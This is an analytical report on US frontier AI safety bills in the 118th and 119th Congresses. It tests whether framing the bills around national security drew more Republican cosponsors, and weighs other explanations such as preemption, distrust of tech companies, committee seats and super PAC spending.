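"Mainly" means that security is the leading reason, not one of several equal reasons. A reference to the "global race" in AI doesn't qualify by itself, because it can refer to economic leadership. The word "security" also doesn't qualify when it means protecting computer systems from intruders.

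Romney's S. 5616 is a clear case of a security-framed bill, judged only by its sponsors' own account because supporters often describe the same bill differently. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as a safeguard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. But Hassan's office wrote that the bill "deals exclusively" with protecting national security, and the Office of Sen. Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) compared the bill's reviews to those of CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks.

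The table applies the rule to all 19 bills. The codes for H.R. 9363, H.R. 9497, H.R. 9720 and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) are based on their titles and main provisions. Borderline bills start in the "other" group and are moved later.

| Bill | Main reason given | Code | Republican signers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | National security | Security | 2 | Yes |
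| H.R. 9914, Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Adversaries and security risks | Security | 6 | No |
| S. 5105, companion to H.R. 9914 | Same | Security | 1 | No |
| S. 2346, Public Health Preparedness and Response to AI Threats | Health emergencies caused by AI misuse | Borderline | 1 | No |
| S. 2399, AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Biological threats | Borderline | 1 | No |
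| H.R. 4702, companion to S. 2399 | Same | Borderline | 1 | No |
| S. 3162, TEST AI Act | Research benefits and hostile users | Borderline | 3 | No |
| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | U.S. leadership, growth and security | Borderline | 4 | No |
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act (2026) | Same, with a reference to adversaries | Borderline | 2 | No |
| S. 2938, AI Risk Evaluation Act | Security, civil liberties and labor | Borderline | 2 | Yes |
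| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Measuring AI risks | Borderline | 1 | No |
| S. 3312, AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Accountability and consumer protection | Other | 4 | Yes |
| S. 4769, VET AI Act | Independent evaluation | Other | 1 | No |
| H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Reliable AI | Other | 4 | No |
| H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | AI flaws and incidents | Other | 1 | No |
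| S. 1792, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees' ability to report dangers | Other | 3 | Yes |
| H.R. 3460, companion to S. 1792 | Same | Other | 2 | Yes |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Federal oversight of frontier AI | Other | 3 | Yes |
| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down | Other | 1 | Yes |

The classification of the biological bills is the most debatable. Budd's and Crenshaw's bills are initially counted outside the security-framed group because their titles refer to biosecurity and public health, and because health officials would carry them out. But Romney's bill, which is in the security-framed group, also covers biological weapons, and anyone who considers such weapons a national security matter by definition would put all three bills in that group.

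Hawley's S. 2938 is nearly as close. Its sense of Congress puts national security first, ahead of public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley gave equal weight to "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections". Blumenthal's statement named threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties but not national security.

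In his statement on the TEST AI Act, Risch cited research benefits and warned about malevolent actors, so the statement could support either code. In H.R. 9363, "security" might mean national security or software security.

### What the counts show

| Coding | Group | Bills | Mean Republican signers | Median | Republican share of signers | Republican-led bills | Exact test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
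| Clear cases only | Security | 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 9 of 17 (53%) | 2 | 0.74 |
| | Other | 16 | 2.1 | 2 | 34 of 77 (44%) | 7–9 | |
| Biological bills moved to security | Security | 6 | 2.0 | 1 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2–3 | 0.27 |
| | Other | 13 | 2.4 | 2 | 31 of 71 (44%) | 7–8 | |
| All eight borderline bills moved | Security | 11 | 2.2 | 2 | About 52% | 4–6 | 0.63 |
| | Other | 8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | About 40% | 5 | |

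Under the first coding, Republicans led two of the three security bills (67 percent) and between 44 and 56 percent of the others. The ranges for Republican-led bills reflect uncertainty over who formally sponsored S. 2346 and H.R. 9363.

The p-values come from an exact rank-sum test, which suits small groups. The test ranks the 19 bills by number of Republican signers, giving tied bills their average rank, and compares the three security bills' total rank with the totals for all 969 possible sets of three. In 721 of those sets, or 74 percent, the total is at least as far from the average as the security bills' total. The p-value is therefore 0.74, so chance alone would usually produce a gap at least this large.

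A high p-value does not prove that framing has no effect, because with only three bills in one group, the test could easily miss a real advantage of one Republican per bill. The test also treats the bills as independent, but S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 are the same proposal, and Marsha Blackburn and Jay Obernolte together supplied 11 of the 43 Republican signatures.

H.R. 9914 has six of the nine Republican signatures in the security group. The other two security bills average 1.5 Republicans, fewer than the bills outside the group.

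The Republican share is steadier, at 52 or 53 percent for security bills under all three codings. But with so few signatures, a difference of nine percentage points is small. If three of the ten signatures on H.R. 9914 were Republican instead of six, the security group's share would be 35 percent.

A better argument for the security frame is that it may attract members whom other AI safety bills do not. Nine Republicans signed at least one of the three security bills, and seven of them signed no other bill in the tally: Mitt Romney, Jerry Moran, Jim Banks, Bob Latta, Pat Harrigan, Darrell Issa and Mariannette Miller-Meeks. But five of the seven signed the antitrust proposal, and its relief for companies may have appealed to them as much as its security purpose.

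The 2025–2026 tally should also include the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), led by Nathaniel Moran and listed in Steptoe's tracker for August 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department set thresholds to identify models that could pose significant national security and public health risks, and would require developers of those models to report certain activity within seven days.

Nathaniel Moran is already among the 14 Republicans counted, so H.R. 9477 would raise that total only if another Republican signed it. Including the bill would bring the number of bills for the 119th Congress to ten and the number led by Republicans to seven or eight. If it were classed as security-framed and Moran were its only Republican, the mean number of Republicans per bill in that group would fall to 2.5 and the median to 1.5.

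### Why raw counts mislead

Sponsors often keep a bill balanced between the parties. At least nine of the 19 bills had equal numbers of Republican and non-Republican signers, including the FRONTIER Act, which had three of each in September 2026. If sponsors add members in pairs, the number of Republicans on a bill is limited by the number of Democrats they recruit, so a fourth Republican willing to sign the FRONTIER Act might have had to wait for a fourth Democrat.

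Pairing sponsors from each party also keeps the Republican share near half, so that share is a poor way to compare frames. But some sponsors did not insist on balance. H.R. 3460 had two Republicans and six Democrats, while H.R. 9914 had more Republicans than Democrats.

**Bills also had very different amounts of time to attract cosponsors.** Romney's S. 5616 had 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, and Thune's S. 3312 had more than 13 months. The July 2026 bills fell between the two, but their time included a summer recess.

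Counting only the Republicans who signed at introduction removes this problem. On that measure, the three security bills have a mean of 3.0 Republicans and a median of 2, compared with a mean of 1.7 and a median of 1 for the other bills. The gap is wider than before because all seven later Republican signatures were on other bills. However, the same exact test gives a p-value of 0.36, and H.R. 9914 again accounts for most of the gap.

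**The tally includes only the 19 bills that at least one Republican signed.** It can show whether security-framed bills attracted more Republicans once they had one, but not whether the security frame helped a Democratic sponsor find the first. Answering that question would require coding all frontier AI safety bills, including those that only Democrats signed.

Party control of each chamber also distorts the count of Republican-led bills. None of the three Senate bills that Republicans led after winning the majority was clearly a security bill.

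### Did weaker duties do the work?

Security bills are about as demanding of companies as other bills. Two of the three clear security bills are voluntary (67 percent), as are ten of the other 16 (63 percent), so a lighter burden on companies probably doesn't explain any greater Republican support for security bills. Comparing voluntary and mandatory bills separately is still useful, because H.R. 9914 lets companies cooperate, while S. 5616 could keep a product off the market.

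| Type of bill | Security-framed | Other bills: number | Mean Republican signers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | S. 5616 (2 Republicans) | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Voluntary | H.R. 9914 (6) and S. 5105 (1) | 10 | 1.9 | 1 |

Among the binding bills, three had more Republican sponsors than Romney's S. 5616, two had the same number and one had fewer. Romney's security argument therefore gave his bill no visible advantage, although that may be because it was pending only briefly. Among the voluntary bills, H.R. 9914 had the most Republican sponsors, while its Senate companion had the minimum needed to be included in the tally.

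Moving the biological bills greatly increases the share of voluntary bills in the security group. After the move, five of its six bills are voluntary, meaning they would place no duties on developers. Those five average 2.0 Republican sponsors, compared with 2.3 for the seven other voluntary bills.

Overall, binding bills had a median of two Republican signers, compared with one for voluntary bills. This is surprising for a party that often objects to regulating business, but both groups leave out bills with no Republican signers. The result would change if most of those bills were binding, as one of Mark Warner's 2026 bills was.

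### One bill under two administrations

A clean test would be to introduce the same bill twice with different justifications. Kessler and Krehbiel studied when members cosponsor bills, and Harbridge studied how partisan cosponsor lists are, but neither study compared the reasons sponsors gave for their bills, so neither answers this question.

The two versions of the Future of AI Innovation Act are the closest natural comparison. They have the same long title (the formal description at the top of a bill), and both call for voluntary standards, testbeds at national laboratories, prize competitions, public datasets and cooperation with other countries.

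| | 2024 version (S. 4178) | 2026 version (S. 3952) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 18, 2024 | February 26, 2026 |
| Sponsor | Cantwell (D) | Young (R) |
| Republicans at introduction | Young and Blackburn | Young and Blackburn |
| Democrats at introduction | Cantwell and Hickenlooper | Cantwell and Hickenlooper |
| Office it would authorize | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
| Values in Young's statement | "our democratic values" | "American values" |
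| Party running the Senate | Democratic | Republican |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* describes the new name as reflecting the Trump administration's shift from AI safety toward rapid growth.

The sponsors adjusted their language accordingly. Under the 2024 bill, the institute would have developed "rigorous testing for advanced AI models", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026) describes a center that would write voluntary guidelines "to promote robust long-term innovation in AI".

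Young's two statements are otherwise similar. He already presented the bill as support for American innovation in April 2024 (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Young, Blackburn offer bipartisan bill to spur AI innovation in America*). The 2024 text also opened with a sense of Congress that AI policy should "maximize the potential" of the technology (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024).

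References to security became somewhat more prominent, but this was a smaller change than the one from a safety institute to an innovation center. The 2026 announcement warned that foreign adversaries were investing heavily in AI, and the description of the testbeds now mentioned tools for finding security risks. But the July 2024 statement and the 2026 announcement both presented economic growth and national security as joint benefits.

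The same four senators, two from each party, signed both versions on the day each was introduced. The new name, which removed the word "safety" and matched a Republican president's program, did not bring in a third Republican at that stage.

Young and Blackburn had already committed to the bill, so their return is weak evidence of how the new language affected anyone else. Later signers would be better evidence. The 2024 version later gained two more Republicans, but the signer list for the 2026 version includes only those who had signed by its introduction.

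The change of lead sponsor from Maria Cantwell to Young is also weak evidence that Republicans changed their views. Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, and lost the chair when Republicans took the Senate. Choosing a lead sponsor from the majority was a sensible way to seek a hearing even if nobody's views had changed.

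The two offices also promoted the 2026 bill differently. Young's office said the bill reflected President Trump's AI Action Plan and the "pro-innovation rebranding" of CAISI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Cantwell's version of the announcement, mentioned Trump's plan only in a quotation from an outside supporter. It linked the bill to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, and one heading still called CAISI the "AI Safety Institute". Sponsors can therefore frame the same bill differently, and classifying it from one sponsor's statement may miss the other's framing.

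The new name might have mattered more to the bill's opponents than to its supporters. Axios reports that in 2024 a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, resisted adding the bill to the annual defense bill. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee when Young reintroduced it. A change in his position could matter more than several new cosponsors, but it would not appear in a cosponsor count. Senators had advanced no comprehensive AI package by October 7, 2026, when MeriTalk reported on the pre-election recess.

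### Warner's bills and the limits of a label

Mark Warner's bills are a test of whether an emphasis on security alone is enough to attract Republicans. The Virginia Democrat is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and has more standing on security than most sponsors of AI bills.

Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) would give the National Security Agency a central role. According to PolicyRisk's summary, frontier developers would have to give the agency their models' weights at least 21 days before release. Those that refused would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only senator introducing it.

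Soon afterward, Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. All three are Democrats, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* notes.

Neither bill is an obvious security case under the coding rule. The long title of S. 5061 refers to "security and safety incidents", which could mean ordinary computer security. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) put national security in its headline alongside workers and innovation. PYMNTS connects the later bill with alarm over rogue AI agents. Adding both bills to the security group, with zero Republicans each, would lower its mean to 1.8 and its median to 1. The comparison would be unfair unless the other group also included its bills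 without Republicans.

Warner worked with Republicans on other AI bills. He was an original cosponsor of Hawley's chatbot bill, and Steptoe lists him with Hawley on a bill requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. In 2024 he introduced the Secure AI Act (S. 4230), which would have created a database of AI security breaches. *AI security bill aims to prevent safety breaches of AI models*, a copy of a Verge story on thevergetoday.pages.dev, names Warner and Thom Tillis (R-North Carolina) in its page title. If Tillis was a cosponsor, he would be the twelfth Republican senator on a qualifying bill in the 118th Congress.

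Warner may have introduced S. 5061 alone because mandatory testing is more demanding than a database, or because the bill came out during his re-election campaign. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of the race, which gave Republicans a reason not to help him. But Romney had found a second Republican for a bill at least as strict, plausibly because he was a Republican himself, so strictness cannot be the whole explanation.

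Security proposals with Republican sponsors can also start with few sponsors. Young and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona), who both sit on the Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill directing the National Security Agency to help protect advanced AI from theft. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* names no other sponsors. The tally excludes this bill for the same reason it excludes Darin LaHood's House bill of the same name.

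The expectation that security attracts Republicans probably comes from bills about China. In Steptoe's tracker, Republicans lead or jointly lead at least 11 proposals that would restrict trade, investment or government purchases involving China and other foreign rivals, or order reports on them. Democrats alone lead only three, sponsored by Gregory Meeks of New York, Eugene Vindman of Virginia and Greg Stanton of Arizona. The imbalance is large, although the tracker is selective and names only lead sponsors, not all cosponsors.

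These China bills differ from frontier safety bills in their targets as well as their language. They mainly restrict foreign buyers, suppliers and investors, while Romney's and Warner's bills would impose requirements on American AI companies. Republicans may be responding to who would bear the burden. If so, presenting a testing bill as a defense against China would not make it as appealing to them.

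### The GUARD Act

Hawley's GUARD Act (S. 3062) attracted more Republicans than any Senate bill in the tally, though it did not rely on national security. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit or produce sexual content with minors. Like other bills on chatbots and minors, it does not count as a frontier AI safety bill.

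*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) describes a launch attended by parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. *S. 3062* (U.S. Senate, 2025) lists six senators at introduction on October 28, 2025, two of them Republicans (Hawley and Katie Britt of Alabama).

Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mike Lee of Utah had also joined the GUARD Act by December 10. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) lists 12 signers in all, so Republicans made up 42 percent. That share is below the 46 percent average for the 19 frontier safety bills, even though the GUARD Act had more Republicans than all but one of them.

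The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee Unanimously* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. The Daily Caller News Foundation gives the vote as 22 to 0. Steptoe lists a House companion led by Blake Moore (R-Utah) and Valerie Foushee (D-North Carolina).

Hawley and Blumenthal led both the GUARD Act and S. 2938 and introduced them 29 days apart, which makes the two bills especially useful to compare. Both would impose penalties on AI companies. S. 2938 put national security first among its reasons, and Hawley was its only Republican sponsor for almost six months, until Blackburn joined in March 2026. The GUARD Act had five Republican sponsors within six weeks. Subject matter could explain the gap as easily as framing, since protecting children from a chatbot is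 a more familiar cause than testing a model for loss of control. But some Republicans were willing to sign a binding AI bill with criminal penalties without an appeal to the threat of a foreign adversary.

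## What besides security explains which Republicans signed?

National security alone can't explain which Republicans signed. Four other explanations are plausible: a trade in which Congress imposes safety duties on developers and overrides state AI laws, distrust of large technology companies, competition with China, and a member's position in Congress, including committee membership. Committee membership fits the most signers in 2023–2024. The trade best fits the three Republicans who signed the FRONTIER Act, and distrust best fits Hawley.

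| Explanation | What it predicts | Republicans it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A trade for preemption | Support for safety duties when the same bill overrides state laws | Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin |
| Distrust of technology companies | Support for binding duties, lawsuits and whistleblower protection | Hawley; partly Blackburn and Grassley |
| Competition and standards | Support for voluntary testing and a standards office | Young, Rounds |
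| Position in Congress | Signers who sit on the relevant committees, know the subject or are about to retire | Commerce Committee Republicans in 2023–2024; Obernolte; Romney |

### A trade for preemption

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many companies would prefer one set of national rules. A Republican who would otherwise oppose federal safety duties might accept them in exchange for uniform national rules.

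Ted Cruz first sought preemption without offering safety duties in return. In 2025 he proposed a ban on state AI regulation as part of the Republican budget bill. Marsha Blackburn worked with him on it but came out against the final version, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban. Cruz, Blackburn and Hawley all voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

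The 99 to 1 vote overstates how many Republicans opposed preemption, because Cruz voted against his own proposal but still wanted preemption. In September 2025 he made preventing "burdensome" state rules part of a new AI plan. The vote does show that he could not keep Republicans united behind a ban on state laws without a federal law to replace them.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). If he is right, supporters of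 preemption still need a statute, which gives members who want safety duties bargaining power. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 contained both halves of the trade. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models, but not on their use, for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* says the draft would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption. CAISI's legal authority would also have expired after three years.

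Each half of the trade had opponents:

- **Labor.** The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).
- **Civil society.** Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for regulation into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the outside audits but wanted states to keep leading. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.
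- **Industry.** NetChoice, which represents Google and Meta among others, supported the effort in general but said the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.

Republicans disagreed about preemption too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter". On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House. The White House had opposed his frontier AI bill in February, calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A preemption clause can therefore lose Republican support for a bill as well as attract it.

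The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) partly met these critics' objections by limiting preemption to rules on catastrophic risk. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia himself would leave such risks to the federal government when they cross state lines, while states handled fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. But preemption would still be strong within the area the bill covers. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a state could not require a developer to obtain outside certification or approval before releasing a model if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk, so states could not create their own version of the federal release review that Romney wanted.

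The same three Republicans backed the draft and the bill: Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin. In their joint announcement, they promised a uniform standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Preemption was therefore a stated reason for the bill, though not necessarily the deciding one.

Trahan's later changes come close to testing whether Obernolte accepted the safety duties in exchange for broad preemption. On November 19, 2026, she proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Obernolte had not signed on to her revised version by December 1, and she might proceed without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. His hesitation is consistent with such an exchange, but he may instead have objected to her other proposals, which were wider incident reporting and new audits of AI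 systems that help build their successors. Democrats had also just won the House, so she had less need of a Republican partner.

Preemption can't explain support for Romney's or Hawley's bills, which would not override state laws. The evidence on Cynthia Lummis is mixed. She told Raw Story (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*) that she is "normally a states' rights girl" but accepts some federal preemption for AI. Yet she had already cosponsored Thune's 2023 bill, which had no section on preemption when it was introduced.

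The trade may matter more for Republicans who have not signed anything. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies together with an override of state laws.

### Distrust of large technology companies

Hawley's public case for his bills is more about workers and families than about the technology. When he introduced S. 2938 in September 2025, he wrote that Congress could not let American jobs "take a back seat to AI". He said the purpose was "to ensure AI works for Americans, not the other way around". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes both statements.

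A day later Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) with Dick Durbin. It would treat AI systems as products, so developers could be liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Hawley said it would let parents and other consumers sue when AI products "harm them or their children".

S. 2938 fits these reasons because it would test whether AI erodes "healthy labor markets", which a bill concerned only with weapons and foreign adversaries would not need to do. Hawley also proposed licensing and legal liability for AI companies in 2023, under a Democratic president, so his position does not depend on which party holds the White House.

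He also cites security, however. In a 2026 interview with Raw Story, he described S. 2938 as "pretty modest" and said the country needed to track AI's national security risks, "because that's a big one". His distrust of companies and his concern about security are both reasons to support federal testing, so his signature can't show which mattered more.

Distrust of AI companies fits part of Blackburn's record. At a September 2025 hearing, she defended state AI laws because they had helped protect copyrighted work that companies might use for training, and she blamed Congress for failing to protect it. This complaint about how AI companies treat artists would help explain her signature on Hawley's testing bill and Grassley's whistleblower bill, but not her early support for voluntary standards and for testbeds at a laboratory in her state.

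If distrust of technology companies were the general explanation, more Republicans would have signed. Four other Republicans had joined Hawley's bill on chatbots and children, the GUARD Act, by December 2025, but none of them signed a frontier safety bill in the tally. Distrust seems to lead Republicans to sign bills about children much more readily than bills about model testing.

Fear of AI companies' power also doesn't explain why H.R. 9914 has the most Republican signers. The bill would relax antitrust law for AI companies, so a member who mainly feared their power would have reason to hesitate before signing it.

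### Competition with China and support for standards

Todd Young presents federal testing as a way to help American companies compete with foreign adversaries. On this view, a government center that develops trusted tests makes American products easier to sell and gives the United States more influence over the standards other countries adopt. A Republican can support such a center without believing that an AI model might escape control.

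Standards work can also directly target Chinese products. The Great American AI Act draft would have had CAISI evaluate foreign AI systems, including security weaknesses that might affect Americans who adopt a foreign competitor's model.

This explanation fits the kind of bill Young signed. Both versions of the Future of AI Innovation Act are voluntary, and he signed none of the binding bills in the tally. It also fits Mike Rounds, who signed only the 2024 version and had defended the Senate's AI roadmap partly by citing foreign competition. It does not fit Hawley or Romney, whose bills would impose obligations on the companies expected to win that competition.

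Supporters and opponents both cite competition, so it barely helps to tell them apart. In his office's announcement of the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI, and Houchin said guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Reason warned that Hawley's bills would set the country back in that competition. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used a similar argument against state laws, which he called "anti-innovation". Whether a member supports these bills probably depends more on how much they think testing slows companies down than on whether they want to beat China.

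### Committee seats, expertise and retirement

Most Republicans who signed the Senate bills of 2023–2024 sat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Eight of the committee's 13 Republicans (62 percent) signed at least one bill in the tally: Thune, Wicker, Jerry Moran, Blackburn, Young, Budd, Capito and Lummis. Of the other 36 Republican senators, only Risch, Rounds and Romney (8 percent) did.

Some of this gap has little to do with the members' opinions. The committee handled four of the seven Senate bills, and a sponsor has good reason to recruit colleagues who will vote on the bill in committee. Its members are also more likely to hear from groups that care about technology, and they have staff who follow it. Budd's seat probably mattered less, because his two bills were about health emergencies. Without him, the committee still supplies seven of the other ten signers.

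The pattern nearly disappeared in 2025–2026, after Cruz became chairman. Only two of the committee's 15 Republicans, Blackburn and Young, signed a counted bill. The other three Republican senators in the tally, Grassley, Hawley and Banks, were not on the committee. A committee seat therefore gives members the opportunity to sign, but they also need a bill they think is worth joining.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte sits on both, Houchin on Energy and Commerce, and Franklin on Science, so all three of the bill's Republicans serve on a committee that would consider it. But dozens of other Republicans on those committees did not sign.

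Technical background as an explanation applies mainly to Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. He signed six of the 19 bills in the main tally for the two Congresses, more than any other Republican. His expertise may explain why he works on the subject and why colleagues chose him to lead the House task force, but not why he favors audits over, say, Cruz's approach. One member is also too few to establish a pattern.

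Retirement is a plausible explanation for two of the sponsors. Rob Portman introduced the 2022 catastrophic-risk bill in his last year in the Senate, and Romney introduced the strictest bill in the tally two weeks before he left. Neither had to worry about reelection or how party leaders might treat him afterward. But Jerry Moran, the only other Republican on Romney's bill, was not retiring, and Hawley had won a new six-year term less than a year before he introduced S. 2938. The House Republicans who signed the July 2026 bills did so about three months before every House seat was up for election.

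By November 2026, signing an AI safety bill was at least as likely to win votes as to lose them, which also weakens the retirement explanation, since it assumes that signing loses votes. In an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A Republican worried about the consequences of signing had more reason to fear donors and party leaders than voters.

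### Campaign money and lobbying

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims and donors. The spending totals and results in the table are from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
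| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at least $25 million each | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

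A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower combined figure, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference may come from spending outside congressional races, such as Leading the Future's $2 million for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

Each network has a Republican arm. Leading the Future's arm, American Mission, accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related super PAC spending in Texas congressional races through mid-March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Public First's arm, Defending Our Values PAC (2026), reported to the Federal Election Commission raising about $5.3 million and spending $4.9 million between January 1 and June 3.

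Most of the money went to races unrelated to the Republican sponsors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. That included $21.3 million on the race of one Democrat, Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law and lost his primary. Only 5 percent of direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. None of these amounts can be attributed to any of the 14 Republicans counted for 2025–2026.

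The clearest link to a Republican sponsor is Public First's support for Celeste Maloy of Utah. NDTV Profit reports that she had introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. If evaluation is the bill's main purpose, it meets the inclusion rule and she would raise the total to 15. Even here, the support could be a reward for a position she already held.

These networks formed too late to explain most of the signatures. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and Public First some months later. Every Republican who signed a bill in the 118th Congress did so before either existed, as did those who signed Grassley's whistleblower bill and its House companion in May and June 2025.

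Money also failed to secure agreement from some candidates who benefited from it. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation that Leading the Future's donors opposed. But spending can affect members who never receive any, because a threat to fund an opponent may be enough to keep them from cosponsoring a bill. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that a group backed by David Sacks, a White House adviser, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda before deciding whom to help or oppose. Cosponsor lists don't show whether a Republican stayed off a bill to avoid such opposition or had never heard of the bill.

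Lobbying is even harder to trace. Federal disclosure reports show what a client spent in a quarter and which chambers its lobbyists contacted, but not which members they met. Public campaigns are easier to see. In June 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Five months later she proposed weakening the preemption clause in her own bill, though the election result had also given her a reason to do so.

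### The free-market objection

Many Republicans have a principled reason not to sign. They think new duties would slow American companies and that existing law can handle most of the harm. Reason makes this case against Hawley's two bills, arguing that time and money spent on "bubble-wrapping" products can't go toward improving them. It also considers his fear of imminent job losses overblown. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

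Cruz offered an alternative in September 2025. His "light-touch" framework had five aims:

- promoting innovation and long-term growth
- protecting free speech
- preventing a patchwork of AI regulation
- stopping harmful uses such as scams and sexual deepfakes of children
- defending human dignity

The framework came with a draft bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would remove rules. An AI company could ask for a waiver from a federal regulation, and the government could grant it for two years at a time. The company would have to list foreseeable risks, explain why the benefits outweighed them and report any incident that caused harm. Consumers could still sue for damages. Each year the White House science office would ask Congress to amend or repeal rules that the program had shown to be unnecessary.

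Roll Call quotes Cruz saying a sandbox "is not a free pass". NetChoice applauded the plan, while Public Citizen's Branch said it would give untested products "hall passes" from rules meant to protect the public. The framework did not include a program to test frontier models for catastrophic risk, although Cruz acknowledged in 2026 that advances in AI brought "very real downside risks".

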